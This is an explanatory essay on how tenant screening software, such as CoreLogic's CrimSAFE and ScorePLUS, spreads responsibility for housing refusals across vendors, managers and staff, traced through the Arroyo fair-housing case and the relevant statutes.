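# How screening software moves decisions away from named people in housing and other regulated fields

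## The parties, the terms and the regulated decisions

Tenant screening means checking people who apply to rent a home. American landlords used to do this by asking around and telephoning references. From the 1990s, as court records and credit information went digital, companies built databases on renters and began to sell reports from them. Many of those reports now include a score or an "accept" or "decline". In a typical refusal, a leasing agent enters an application, the software returns "decline", the agent clicks to confirm, and the applicant receives a refusal in the building's name.

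It is hard to say who made the decision. The agent who clicked may not have chosen the criteria or seen the records behind the result, and may have had no power to give a different answer. Someone higher up chose the criteria, perhaps years before this applicant applied. A vendor ran the search and produced the result on the screen. Eric Dunn, who litigates for tenants at the National Housing Law Project, told the news organization ProPublica in 2022 that when renters complain, the screening company says landlords choose the criteria, and the landlord says the screening company makes the decision.

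### Who takes part in a rental application

The owner, who may be a retired couple or an investment fund, holds title to the building and ultimately collects the rent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is one of the federal agencies that enforce credit-reporting law. Its *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) put the number of landlords at 10 to 12 million, with about 45 million rental units between them as of 2018. Most landlords are individuals with one to four units, but business entities own slightly more of the units (45%) than individuals do (41%). Someone with two apartments can do every job in the process herself, which a fund with thousands cannot.

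Larger owners usually rely on a management company, which advertises apartments, takes applications and signs leases. The owner and the management company together are the *housing provider*. Executives at the management company ordinarily pick the screening vendor and approve the *settings*, which are the criteria and thresholds entered into the software before it screens anyone, such as a minimum credit score of 700. A regional manager below them supervises a group of buildings and can often make exceptions. Bob Withers, a retired regional manager who had overseen thousands of apartments in Maryland and Virginia, told ProPublica that he would typically *override* a denial, meaning decide against the recommendation, several times a month. Often the applicant had medical debt, a foreclosure or student loans but otherwise looked fine to him. The *site staff* are the leasing agents and the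 property manager at the building, and they are usually the only people the applicant meets.

The *screening company* gathers court, credit and other records, matches them to the applicant and sells the result. The result is a *screening recommendation* if it includes a message about how the applicant fares against set criteria. That message can be a score, an "accept" or "decline", or just a line saying that the search found records.

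Who sets the criteria varies by product. Guidance from the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2024) explained that the housing provider, the screening company or both may set them, and that the screening company decides whether there are defaults and which options a client can choose from. A landlord who picks every setting may therefore still be limited to the options the screening company offers.

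The screening industry, by contrast, describes the landlord as the decision-maker. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CFPB, which share enforcement of credit-reporting law, asked how landlords set criteria and use screening products. The screening companies' trade body, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), replied that a recommendation results from applying the client's own criteria to a tool or score, and goes to the client for review (CDIA, 2023). This description seems right for products in which the landlord specifies "knock-out" rules on income or evictions. It fits less well where the vendor's proprietary model produces the score, since the landlord may have chosen the cutoff without knowing what puts an applicant above or below it.

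### One refusal without software

The terms for the parts of a decision are easiest to define in a case where one person makes the whole decision. For example, a landlord owns a four-unit building and rents it out herself. A man applies for an apartment. She requires that rent take no more than a third of a tenant's income, and he meets that rule, but his last landlord tells her that he paid late five times in a year. He explains that he was between jobs. She considers his explanation, is not persuaded, and turns him down.

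She has *authority*, the right to make the decision and have it stand. She has formal authority, the right on paper, because she owns the building. She also has real authority, effective control over what happens, because nobody gives her the answer or can reverse her decision.

She also holds every *decision right*. A decision right is the assigned power over one step of a decision, such as setting the criteria, approving an applicant or waiving a criterion. In a company, three people who have never met can each hold one of these rights.

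*Judgment* is the weighing of the facts of a particular case. She used judgment when she weighed the late payments against the lost job. The income rule involved no judgment about this man, because she had decided on it before he called. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. If he asks why, she must answer, and if he sues for discrimination, she is the defendant.

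Her judgment may still be prejudiced, and an applicant who cannot see how she treated the others has little hope of proving it. The screening industry makes the same point. According to ProPublica, CDIA told a Senate committee in 2021 that screening uses "race-neutral data" and removes subjectivity that could be a source of discrimination. SafeRent, a large screening company, advertised its models as "eliminating reliance on judgment calls by the leasing staff", according to the CFPB.

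I think the claim that screening software moves decisions away from named people can be read in two ways. In the first, a firm that adopts a rule has already decided every case the rule covers, so the agent's click is clerical and authority remains with the firm. In the second, the firm decided only something general, such as that a six-year-old eviction filing should count against applicants, and nobody decided about this applicant, whose landlord filed by mistake and dropped the case. Both readings can be true of the same refusal. They differ on whether it was worth having a person weigh the particular facts.

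### What three statutes require

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in renting, selling or financing homes because of race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status, which mostly means having children. The statute bans an outcome without specifying who must cause it, and HUD interpreted this to mean that companies other than the landlord can be liable, an interpretation that courts have also considered. The Act covers intentional discrimination, such as HUD's example of waiving a requirement for White applicants but not for similarly situated Black applicants. Staff discretion therefore creates legal risk for housing providers, which gives them a legitimate reason to limit it.

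A rule can discriminate unlawfully even when it is applied uniformly. *Disparate impact* is the unjustified, disproportionate harm that a neutral rule does to a protected group, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. For example, a landlord who refuses everyone with a criminal or eviction record will disproportionately exclude Black and Hispanic applicants, because they are overrepresented in criminal and housing courts. The landlord can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate interest, such as getting the rent paid. The question is then whether a less exclusionary rule would have served that interest as well. Software that applies a rule consistently can therefore address concerns about favoritism without resolving whether the rule itself has a disparate impact.

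Federal enforcement of this second branch has weakened. In February 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed that HUD had removed its tenant-screening guidance from its website. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025) reports two explanations from HUD that are hard to reconcile. HUD said that officials had taken the guidance down to review whether it was consistent with an executive order, and also that the department was updating its website while the guidance remained in effect. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, the housing magazine Shelterforce reported. Neither step changed the statute, which also allows applicants to bring their own suits.

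The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the information in tenant screening reports, which it treats as consumer reports, like credit files. The screening company must follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy, investigate disputes, and leave out most kinds of negative information after a set period (criminal convictions can stay on a report indefinitely). The landlord must notify the applicant of any *adverse action* based even in part on the report. Adverse action means a refusal or worse terms, so the duty can apply even when the landlord accepts the applicant. ProPublica described an artist, Chloe Crawford, whose credit score was 788 out of 850 but whose tenant score was only 685 out of 1,000. The landlord accepted her, but on the day she moved in asked for an extra month's rent as a deposit. She showed her paystubs to a property manager, who relented. The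 Act regulates the accuracy of the data and notice to the applicant, but it lets the landlord choose almost any criterion, even a poor one.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to lenders and generally does not cover ordinary apartment leases. It forbids creditors to discriminate on some of the same grounds as the Fair Housing Act, and also on marital status, age and income from public assistance. Lenders must respond to applicants, usually within 30 days of a completed application, and a lender that refuses must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Of the duties in the three statutes, this one bears most directly on who made the decision, because a lender can state specific reasons only if somebody there can find out what they were.

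### The same question outside housing

A *regulated decision* is one about housing, work, credit, insurance or public benefits for which the law sets duties such as non-discrimination or notice. These duties assume that someone made the decision and had reasons for it. Recommendation software makes that assumption less reliable in the same way in each field, though different people use it.

Employers buy background checks much as landlords do, but the law treats job candidates better than tenants. An employer planning to reject someone over a report must first give them a copy, which leaves time to spot an error. Mortgage lenders largely evaluate borrowers with recommendation systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two enterprises that dominate the housing finance market, according to GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025). A health insurer's doctor may sign a refusal to pay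 for treatment after software has flagged the claim, and a caseworker may pass on an eligibility result that a benefits system has calculated. Doctors and caseworkers have professional standing that leasing agents lack, but a signature alone does not show whether they used it.

### How large the industry is and how common recommendations are

Nobody knows how many screening companies there are, because no federal register exists. The CFPB cited an informal estimate of 650 from 2006, and HUD wrote of "hundreds". Advocates often put the number of tenant screening companies at 2,000, which looks too high. ProPublica reported an industry survey that found nearly 2,000 companies in 2019, but it covered all background screening, including checks on job applicants.

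Revenue is about $1.3 billion a year, but this figure is also uncertain. The CFPB took it from a market research firm's 2019 report, and writers were still repeating it in 2025. The market also seems to be concentrating. One market participant told the CFPB that four firms (RealPage, Yardi, MRI and Entrata) held between 55% and 70% of the market for rental management software, including screening, though the agency did not verify the claim. If it is roughly right, one vendor's default setting can affect many buildings.

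Most landlords use screening reports. The CFPB inferred this partly from a 2022 survey in which 68% of renters said they paid application fees, which typically cover the cost of a report. The official sources do not include a figure for how many landlords also receive a recommendation. GAO described scores and recommendations in July 2025 but did not estimate how many owners get them.

The best available numbers come from *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) by TechEquity, a technology and housing advocacy group. It combines surveys of 400 landlords in California and 100 each in Georgia and North Carolina. Sixty percent received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, and 17.4% received predictions about the applicant's conduct, such as whether they would break the lease or damage the property. 36.5% said they followed the recommendation without additional review.

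I would treat these figures as rough. TechEquity cautions that the samples are modest, and the landlords were describing their own habits. The figures also differ between editions. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) put the share of Californian landlords receiving AI scores or recommendations at "almost two-thirds", while the update puts it at 57.5%. TechEquity treats as meaningful a gap between landlords with one to four units, 38.9% of whom followed recommendations without further review, and larger ones, at 33.5%. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in a sample of 600, and the CFPB had reported the opposite tendency, that small landlords seem to prefer more discretion.

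The 36.5% figure bears most directly on who decides. It is a share of all the landlords surveyed, so the share among those who get a recommendation may well be higher. But landlords who followed a recommendation without further review might have made the same decision after reading the file. Some could not have read much of a file, because the landlord sometimes receives only a score or recommendation, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, found in *Digital Denials*.

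## How a screening product produces its message

A landlord who receives only "decline" sees the last of several steps, and people settled most of the earlier ones before the applicant applied. Screening companies rarely explain these steps in public, but CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, since renamed SafeRent Solutions, had to explain them in court. Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man, had been turned away from a Connecticut apartment building after a search with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-record product, and his mother sued the company. The findings of fact in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023) describe the product largely as it worked in 2016, so some details may have changed.

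### From a name to an offense category

A leasing agent enters the applicant's name, date of birth and current address. CoreLogic's software uses a proprietary method to match them against a database of more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions, and produces a report almost instantly. CoreLogic has no contact with the applicant at this stage, so he cannot point out that a record belongs to someone else with his name.

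Courts describe offenses in their own words. Naeem Kayani, who ran CoreLogic's rental division, testified that the database held about 10 million different offense descriptions, according to the transcripts in *Joint Appendix Volume 4 of 4* (2024). CrimSAFE sorts these into 36 subcategories, which largely follow an FBI scheme. The subcategories for crimes against persons include homicide, kidnapping, nonviolent family offenses and a catch-all called "all other person related offenses".

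If a description has come up before, the software looks up its subcategory in a master table. If it is new, an employee or contractor assigns one by hand, as the same court explained in a 2020 ruling reprinted in *Joint Appendix Volume 2 of 4* (2024). That person exercises judgment about a phrase such as "retail theft" rather than about any applicant. Every later applicant with that phrase on his record gets the same classification. A housing provider would struggle to check the classification, because the detailed criminal report did not show which subcategory CoreLogic had chosen.

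### The 144 settings

CrimSAFE also sorts each record by severity and outcome, using four columns: felony conviction, other felony charge, other conviction, and other criminal charge. With 36 rows, the settings form has 144 cells. The customer enters a lookback period in each cell, and a record that falls within that period disqualifies the applicant. The period can be from 0 to 99 years for a conviction and from 0 to 7 years for a charge. The seven-year maximum matches the Fair Credit Reporting Act's time limit for charges.

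Suppose a woman was charged with non-felony shoplifting two years ago and has not been convicted. She applies to two buildings that both use CrimSAFE. Executives at the first entered a three-year lookback period for theft under "other criminal charge", so the leasing agent there sees "Record(s) Found". Executives at the second entered one year, so the agent there sees "Accept". Nobody at either building had to ask what happened in the shop or to the case.

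The columns also don't separate pending charges, dropped charges and acquittals, though many people would consider the differences important. In January 2019 CoreLogic told WinnResidential, which managed Arroyo's building and over 120,000 apartments nationwide, that it planned to add a filter for acquittals and abandoned prosecutions. Until a vendor offers such a filter, a customer who wants to treat an acquitted applicant differently has to do so by hand after the match.

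A customer who left cells blank could end up refusing more applicants. CoreLogic warned on a training slide that "Failure to configure will result in high declines", but did not explain the mechanism there. The customer was responsible for filling in each category, but CoreLogic chose how strict an unconfigured one would be.

Customers had the final say over their screening settings, but CoreLogic helped to shape their choices. The company's position was that customers made all the choices about criteria, and Kayani testified that it did not select settings, tell customers which ones to use or have authority to change them. The District Court found that when housing providers asked for advice, account managers told them what other customers had chosen and said the final decision was theirs. A customer with no view of her own about arson or disorderly conduct might copy the others. In a summary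 of its January 2019 review with WinnResidential, CoreLogic listed the manager's current settings under a note to "possibly increase" them if the manager was having trouble with a "criminal element".

### What reaches the leasing office

The customer can also rewrite the message. CoreLogic offered "accept" and "decline" on a 2012 paper form. By 2016, when Arroyo applied, the default message for an applicant with a disqualifying record was "Record(s) Found", while an applicant without one still got "Accept". Kayani testified that the wording was deliberate. Some customers changed the message to "further review". The underlying match is the same whichever phrase appears, but "further review" gives an agent a reason to open the file that "decline" does not.

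WinnResidential's version of the message contained a request for staff to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then follow the building's screening policies. CoreLogic's software printed this under the heading "Lease Decision" and repeated it further down, after a statement that the search had found "disqualifying records". Agents therefore received a conclusion and a request to check it in the same document. CoreLogic had been less ambiguous in its 2015 sales proposal to WinnResidential, also in *Joint Appendix Volume 2 of 4*. It promised that CrimSAFE would deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision" to staff and relieve them of interpreting search results.

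Checking a match requires seeing the record, and the customer could also choose who saw it. CoreLogic gave each new user full access by default, including the offense, filing date and outcome where available. A customer could uncheck a box so that some users saw only that records existed. WinnResidential hid the records from site staff and showed them only to selected senior managers. One of its executives explained that personal interests, such as commissions, might influence leasing agents. That is a reasonable worry, but the instruction to verify the records still went to agents who could not see them.

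The evidence conflicted on whether a customer could hide the records from everybody. Before trial, the plaintiffs cited a 2016 training document stating that unchecking the box removed access for all of a customer's users. When the judge asked Kayani about this at trial, he said the customer had to give at least one person access. If he was right, someone at the customer's company could always have viewed the records, but the software did not require that person to do so before a refusal went out.

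CrimSAFE could produce the refusal letter too. CoreLogic provided a sample, the housing provider wrote a template, and the software inserted the applicant's name and address. Staff could print the letter and hand it over, or the housing provider could have CrimSAFE email it automatically after a delay, during which staff could cancel it. WinnResidential used the email option for a time, though not at Arroyo's building.

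With the email option, a refusal goes out automatically unless an employee intervenes, so an applicant can be refused because the employee was too busy to act. A printed letter leaves the application open until someone refuses it. A housing provider could still describe both as having a human in the process.

### How many applicants the filter lets through

CoreLogic also sold a cheaper product, CrimCHECK, which showed the customer every criminal record it matched to an applicant. Among the same pool of applicants, 14% had a record reported without the filter and 6% with it. More than half of the people with a matched record therefore passed without a leasing agent having to consider their past. This counts in the filter's favor, because an agent with CrimCHECK's full list could have turned down any of them over an old misdemeanor, and two agents might have treated the same misdemeanor differently.

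These percentages come from Kayani's own research. As he explained in *Joint Appendix Volume 4 of 4*, they cover only applicants in Connecticut whom CoreLogic screened from 2016 to 2019. They count the people CoreLogic matched to a record, who may differ from the people who had one.

The share was smaller at WinnResidential, where CrimSAFE found disqualifying records in 762 searches in 2018, or 2.2% of the company's applicants, down from 2.8% the year before. CoreLogic had reported in its 2015 proposal that 23% of WinnResidential's applicants over the previous 13 months (5,573 of 24,243) had some criminal record. The years differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the settings filtered out most records. The 762 matches did not necessarily lead to refusals, because a housing provider could accept an applicant despite a match and enter the acceptance in CrimSAFE.

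### Scores and thresholds

A single record inside CrimSAFE's lookback period triggers its message, and ten years of rent paid on time cannot offset it. A statistical score combines many facts into one number. For the SafeRent Score, the housing provider sets a threshold, and the company compares the applicant's score with it to recommend "decline" or "accept with conditions." The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts describes this process in *Mary Louis and Monica Douglas v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* (2024), an order on the settlement of a discrimination suit.

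CoreLogic explained an earlier score, Registry ScorePLUS, in more detail in the 2015 proposal to WinnResidential. Its analysts used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each fact about a tenant predicted a default in a large sample of past leases. The resulting model used more than 600 attributes, including credit history, lawsuits by landlords, payday loans and details of the apartment itself. It scored applicants from 200 (highest risk) to 800 (lowest risk). The score did not include criminal history, so an applicant could pass it and still fail CrimSAFE.

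The customer set the score cutoffs for "accept", "accept with conditions" and "decline", and could vary them by property. It could also set the ratio of rent to income and add automatic refusals, such as for applicants with a housing court violation. An automatic refusal makes the score work more like CrimSAFE, because one fact decides the result regardless of how the model weighs the others. The list of adjustable features did not include the model's weights.

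Suppose a building sets its threshold at 600. One applicant scores 602 and the software recommends accepting her. Another scores 598 and gets "decline". The model rates them as almost equally risky, and it probably cannot measure risk finely enough for four points to mean much. A leasing agent who met both might prefer the second, but she cannot say why he scored four points lower. With CrimSAFE, an executive with access to the settings and records could at least name the charge and the lookback period behind a result. If the vendor re-estimates its model, the two recommendations could switch even if no one at the building changes anything.

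The threshold may also reflect things unrelated to the applicant. CoreLogic advertised management reports that would help WinnResidential adjust its criteria "in response to market conditions". It also described calls every two weeks in which its staff and the manager's staff had discussed three properties until their acceptance rates were in "a good range". A landlord with many empty apartments has a sensible reason to lower the threshold to 590, which would admit both applicants in the example. An applicant may therefore get a "decline" because the building is nearly full or because the applicant is risky, and the agent cannot tell which from the message.

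The table sets out who made each choice in the two CoreLogic designs.

| Choice | CrimSAFE | ScorePLUS |
|---|---|---|
| Which records belong to the applicant | Vendor | Vendor |
| How to classify or weigh the facts | Vendor, through 36 subcategories and four columns | Vendor, through a statistical model |
| Where to draw the line | Customer, through 144 lookback periods | Customer, through score thresholds for each property |
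| Extra rules | Customer can accept an applicant despite a match | Customer can add automatic refusals |
| Whether site staff see the full reports | Customer | Customer |

Customers made choices that mattered in both designs, which supports the view that authority stayed with them. But a customer who set CrimSAFE's lookback periods had at least stated a rule about theft or assault, while one who set a ScorePLUS threshold chose how much risk to accept and left the vendor to determine who was risky.

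CoreLogic could also connect the score to a building's lease management software. With this feature, which CoreLogic called "Move-In Security", the widely used property management system Yardi Voyager blocked staff from starting the move-in process for an applicant who received a "decline". A leasing agent's disagreement with the score would not have been enough to let the applicant move in.

### Wrong people and old records

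All of this assumes that the records belong to the applicant and are up to date. No official figure exists for how often they are not, but federal regulators have alleged problems at several companies. In 2018 the FTC alleged that RealPage had for years linked applicants to criminal records based on an exact match of last name and an inexact match of first name, middle name or date of birth. RealPage paid $3 million to settle. AppFolio, which also sells property management software, paid $4.25 million in 2020 to settle allegations that included reporting eviction and criminal records more than seven years old. In 2023 TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million to settle FTC and CFPB allegations that its rental screening reports had listed the same eviction case more than once and included sealed cases. Because all three companies settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

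To measure errors in the underlying data, Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared private background checks on 101 people in New Jersey with their official state records (*The Problem with Criminal Records*, 2024). Sixty percent had at least one false entry on a check from a regulated company. Nearly all also had something missing, so not all the errors hurt them. Because the sample was small and consisted of people with criminal records, the 60 percent figure does not apply to renters in general.

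Adam Porton, Ashley Gromis and Matthew Desmond examined 3.6 million eviction court records from 12 states in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021) and found that on average 22% were ambiguous about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. CoreLogic searched landlord and tenant cases by name and address, and it collected filings as well as judgments because many cases never reach a judgment. It told WinnResidential that former landlords had sued 14.55% of WinnResidential's applicants, some of whom presumably won or settled.

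A careful person at the end of the process could catch some of these mistakes if they saw the record, such as a wrong middle name or an offense in a state where the applicant has never lived. When the letter is automatic or the file is hidden, an existing matching error is more likely to lead to a refusal.

### AI leasing agents

Neither CrimSAFE nor ScorePLUS needed a language model. Many of the features vendors have added recently run before the screening message appears. By 2025 RealPage (with Lumina) and AppFolio (with Realm-X) were promoting AI agents that answer renters' questions, arrange tours and follow up with people who have inquired. EliseAI specializes in similar assistants. Other tools check applicants' documents. Snappt, for example, examines paystubs and bank statements for signs of editing, which gives the landlord another result to accept or question.

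An assistant that answers applicants' questions can affect who decides without approving or refusing anyone. A woman with a criminal charge from two years ago might once have asked the leasing agent whether it was worth paying the application fee, and a sympathetic agent could have called the regional manager. If software answers her instead, it can give her the written criteria at any hour and give every applicant the same reply. Whether it passes her question to someone who can make an exception depends on another setting the housing provider chose before she got in touch.

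Older screening products could already carry out most of a refusal. CrimSAFE could find a record and email the refusal letter, and Voyager could block the move-in after a low score. A landlord who combined these functions with an AI assistant could take a person from first inquiry to refusal without any employee reading her application. The software would not need authority to reject applicants for this to happen, and the vendors' use of the word "agents" does not establish that it has such authority.

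## One refusal traced through five parties

People carried out most of the steps in refusing Mikhail Arroyo. A site manager ran the search and told his mother the result, and a regional manager and vice presidents later dealt with her objections. Because she sued the screening company, much of what the managers and vice presidents did is on record, mainly in the findings the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut made after a ten-day trial in 2022.

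### From the screening to the settlement

An accident in July 2015 left Arroyo with a brain injury and unable to walk, speak or look after himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and his mother, Carmen Arroyo, planned to care for him. She rented a one-bedroom apartment at ArtSpace Windham, a building that WinnResidential managed. She told the site manager that her son was disabled and that she wanted a two-bedroom apartment for them both. The manager asked for paperwork so that the company could check her son's background.

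On April 26, 2016, the site manager entered his details into CrimSAFE. The credit result was "Accept with Conditions" and the criminal result was "Record(s) Found". The only detail given was a "criminal court action" in Pennsylvania, and the manager could not open the record from her account. By the next day, she had told Carmen Arroyo that the application had failed and had given her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. The building's tenant selection plan required written notice of every refusal, but Carmen Arroyo never received a letter.

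The record was a shoplifting charge from about a year before the accident, and no court had convicted him of it. The charge was nearly two years old when he applied, so WinnResidential's lookback period for it must have been at least two years.

Over the following months, Carmen Arroyo spoke to WinnResidential many times, explaining her son's condition and asking why the company had refused him. The regional manager took the matter to vice presidents, but the company did not change its answer. In November Arroyo moved into a two-bedroom apartment alone. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that helps people who may have faced housing discrimination, then contacted the regional manager. On December 12 it requested a reasonable accommodation, which is an exception made to a rule when a disabled person needs it to have equal access to housing.

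In February 2017 she filed a complaint with the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which investigates discrimination. She had also sent her son's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which told her in April that the charge had been withdrawn. The commission held a hearing on June 13, and on June 23 WinnResidential accepted him. By then he had spent almost 14 more months in the nursing home. In August, WinnResidential and ArtSpace agreed to pay $50,000 and train staff in fair housing law.

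In the later lawsuit, both sides agreed that Arroyo's disabilities made it impossible for him to commit crimes. The agreement appears in Connecticut Fair Housing Center and CoreLogic's *Joint Appendix, Volume 1 of 4* (2024), a collection of papers from the case. Anyone who knew about both the injury and the charge could have seen that the charge did not indicate how he would behave as a tenant. But on the day of the screening, CoreLogic had the charge and did not know that he was disabled, while the site manager knew that he was disabled and could not see the charge. WinnResidential's executives could have looked up the charge, but nothing in the findings suggests that they had heard of him yet.

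### Who did what

The table covers the screening company, three levels of the management company, and the owner. "Unclear" means neither the trial findings nor the agreed facts settle the point.

| Party | Set the criteria? | Saw the record? | Could approve him? | Told the applicant? | Answered for it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening company (CoreLogic) | Designed the categories, but did not choose the lookback periods | Its software matched the record; unclear whether any employee looked | No | No, but it supplied a letter with his name filled in | Yes, as defendant in the federal lawsuit |
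| Site manager | No sign of it | No | Unclear | Yes, by word of mouth | Not a party to either case |
| Regional manager | No sign of it | Unclear | Unclear; he passed the matter upward | Unclear | Signed the company's answer, spoke at the hearing and testified at trial |
| Executives | Yes, for the company | Had access; unclear whether anyone looked before the refusal | Yes | No sign of it | One testified at trial; their company settled |
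| Building owner (probably Artspace Windham LP) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of it | Probably, as a party to the settlement |

The owner's part is the hardest to establish, although an owner who hands over this much of the work can still be liable for the result. Carmen Arroyo's complaint named a partnership, Artspace Windham LP, alongside the management company. The name suggests that the partnership owned the building, but neither the findings nor the agreed facts identify the owner. The partnership and WinnResidential answered the commission jointly, and the regional manager signed for both, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone on the owner's side knew about the lookback periods or had heard of Arroyo before the complaint arrived. The findings also leave out how the two split the $50,000.

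The site manager could evidently pass on a refusal within a day. It is unclear whether she could have accepted him, because the executives believed that decisions about people with records were the responsibility of someone more senior. CrimSAFE had a menu for entering an acceptance despite a match, but the findings do not establish whether WinnResidential let site managers use it. If it did not, she needed permission to accept him but not to refuse him.

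Accounts also differ on what Carmen Arroyo learned and from whom. In a 2019 declaration, she wrote that WinnResidential had told her the refusal was because of disqualifying criminal records. At trial, she testified that she had not learned the reason when she heard about the refusal (*Joint Appendix Volume 4 of 4*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that she learned of the shoplifting charge from WinnResidential, but in her declaration she wrote that she had found out on her own what the record was. The court's opinion, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2026), upheld the ruling that CoreLogic was not liable for the refusal.

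The findings also do not identify who finally accepted her son. The District Court established only that CoreLogic had no part in that decision. At the June 2017 hearing, the regional manager said he knew there had been conversations about letting Arroyo move in, but he did not know what people had said in them. This suggests that someone above him, or the company's lawyers, made the decision.

Connecticut Fair Housing Center and CoreLogic's *Joint Appendix, Volume 3 of 4* (2024) reproduces a tally that appears to show how often staff departed from CrimSAFE's result. It covers reports for "multiple properties" between January 2016 and July 2019. Of 116,311 reports, 3,317 were "subject to decline", and the tally lists zero "agent amended decisions". It does not name the customer or define "amended", but its volume, about 33,000 reports a year, is close to WinnResidential's (762 matches at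 2.2% implies roughly 35,000 in 2018). If these were WinnResidential's buildings, the tally should include at least one exception, because the company accepted Arroyo in June 2017. The count is probably zero because staff who made exceptions did not enter them in that part of the software.

### What the managers said about their own roles

WinnResidential's executives had hidden criminal records from site staff in case leasing commissions influenced their decisions. Agents usually earn commissions by filling apartments, so the executives were presumably worried that staff would be too lenient. The District Court suggested that a housing provider might also restrict access to prevent local staff from wrongly refusing people, to leave the review to someone with special training, or to protect applicants' privacy.

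These are good reasons if someone senior reviews the record. That would have been little work for WinnResidential, since 762 matches in a year is about three per working day across the whole company. But the court's account of Arroyo's refusal does not mention anyone opening his record before the site manager turned him down. According to the *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), which Connecticut Fair Housing Center and Carmen Arroyo filed on appeal, executives had to log in to a separate part of CoreLogic's system and search for the file. If none of them did, the rule that kept the record from the site manager meant that nobody reviewed it.

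The regional manager gave a different account in the March 2017 answer to the commission, stating that WinnResidential and the partnership did not know the facts behind the criminal findings. He said they hired a vendor, trusted its results and based their decisions on them. Applicants could get the details from CoreLogic, he said, correct any errors, and then either reapply or ask for an accommodation "with full details".

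At the hearing he said the main problem was that "we were not provided information related to what they were attempting to have waived". He was asking the family to explain a record that his own company's executives could look up. Carmen Arroyo had spent months trying to get the file from CoreLogic without success.

At the trial in October 2022, he testified that WinnResidential did have a way to get the details, which contradicted the answer he had signed. He also testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided whether an applicant qualified, whereas the signed answer had described the decisions as the company's own.

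The court did not believe him. It noted that he was unsure about most of his answers and had almost no memory of the events, and it preferred the testimony of the executive vice president. This is a sound reason to reject his description of the product, but it leaves open how he understood CrimSAFE in 2016, when Carmen Arroyo needed someone to look again at the refusal. The 2017 answer is closer to the events, but he signed it to defend the company against a discrimination complaint, and pointing to the vendor helped that defense. His statements are weak evidence that the software decided anything. They are better evidence that a manager responsible for the building could go a year without finding out what the charge was, although people in his company had access to it.

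### What CoreLogic promised and what it disclaimed

CoreLogic also described the decision in more than one way. In its August 2015 proposal, eight months before Arroyo applied, it promised WinnResidential "an accept/decline leasing decision". According to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, CoreLogic also said in the proposal that customers who wanted their "rental decisions automated" could hide the full reports from on-site staff. In a product brief from around 2016, the company advertised that CrimSAFE "automates the evaluation of criminal records".

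But the contract WinnResidential had signed in March 2010 with CoreLogic's predecessor, First Advantage SafeRent, made WinnResidential solely responsible for using the reports lawfully. It also provided that CoreLogic was not WinnResidential's agent, meaning that CoreLogic did not act on its behalf. In keeping with the contract, CoreLogic's trainers told site staff to confirm that a record belonged to the applicant and then consult the building's own policies. They also told customers to designate someone to receive the full records.

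CoreLogic's software filled in Arroyo's name and address on a refusal letter and attached it to the screening report. The site manager therefore received the request to verify Arroyo's records together with a letter beginning "At this time we are unable to approve your application". The letter also stated that the reporting agencies, which included CoreLogic, "did not make the decision to take adverse action" and could not give specific reasons for it.

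The District Court seems to have given this last statement too much weight by treating it as a sign that customers knew the decision was theirs. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires such a statement whenever a landlord refuses someone because of a screening report, so it would appear in the letter even if the landlord had not considered the applicant at all.

The court had better grounds in the contract, the training and the option to accept someone despite a match. It dismissed much of the "decline" language as older advertising that conflicted with newer materials. It also inferred that the criminal results' message, "Record(s) Found", could not be a decision, because the credit results still used "decline". But the proposal was not very old when Arroyo applied, and WinnResidential itself had received it. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center quotes an unnamed trial witness who called "records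 found" "a soft way of saying 'you're declined.'"

The sales text and the contract can be reconciled. The paragraph of the 2015 proposal that promised a leasing decision also contained the words "You set the policies", addressed to the customer. On this description, executives decide in advance and the software delivers their decision to staff at the building. The contract determines who bears the legal risk if the policies are unlawful. The training does not fit this description, because staff who receive a finished decision have nothing left to verify.

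Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh study arrangements of this kind in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). An algorithmic supply chain is a set of organizations that each provide part of an automated system, such as the data, the model or the product a customer uses. Each may know little about the organizations more than a step or two away. The researchers call the limit of what an organization can see its "accountability horizon". They argue that this limit makes it hard for any one organization to account for the whole chain.

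In Arroyo's case, a Pennsylvania court supplied a record to CoreLogic, which supplied a result to WinnResidential. CoreLogic never dealt with applicants before a refusal, so it did not know about his disabling injury. The supply chain does not explain why the site manager was unaware of the charge. WinnResidential's executives could open the record, but they had set a permission that kept the site manager from seeing it.

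### Three explanations for the missing decider

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's actions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He proposed that to be held responsible, a person must have helped cause the outcome by an act or omission, and must not have acted out of ignorance or compulsion.

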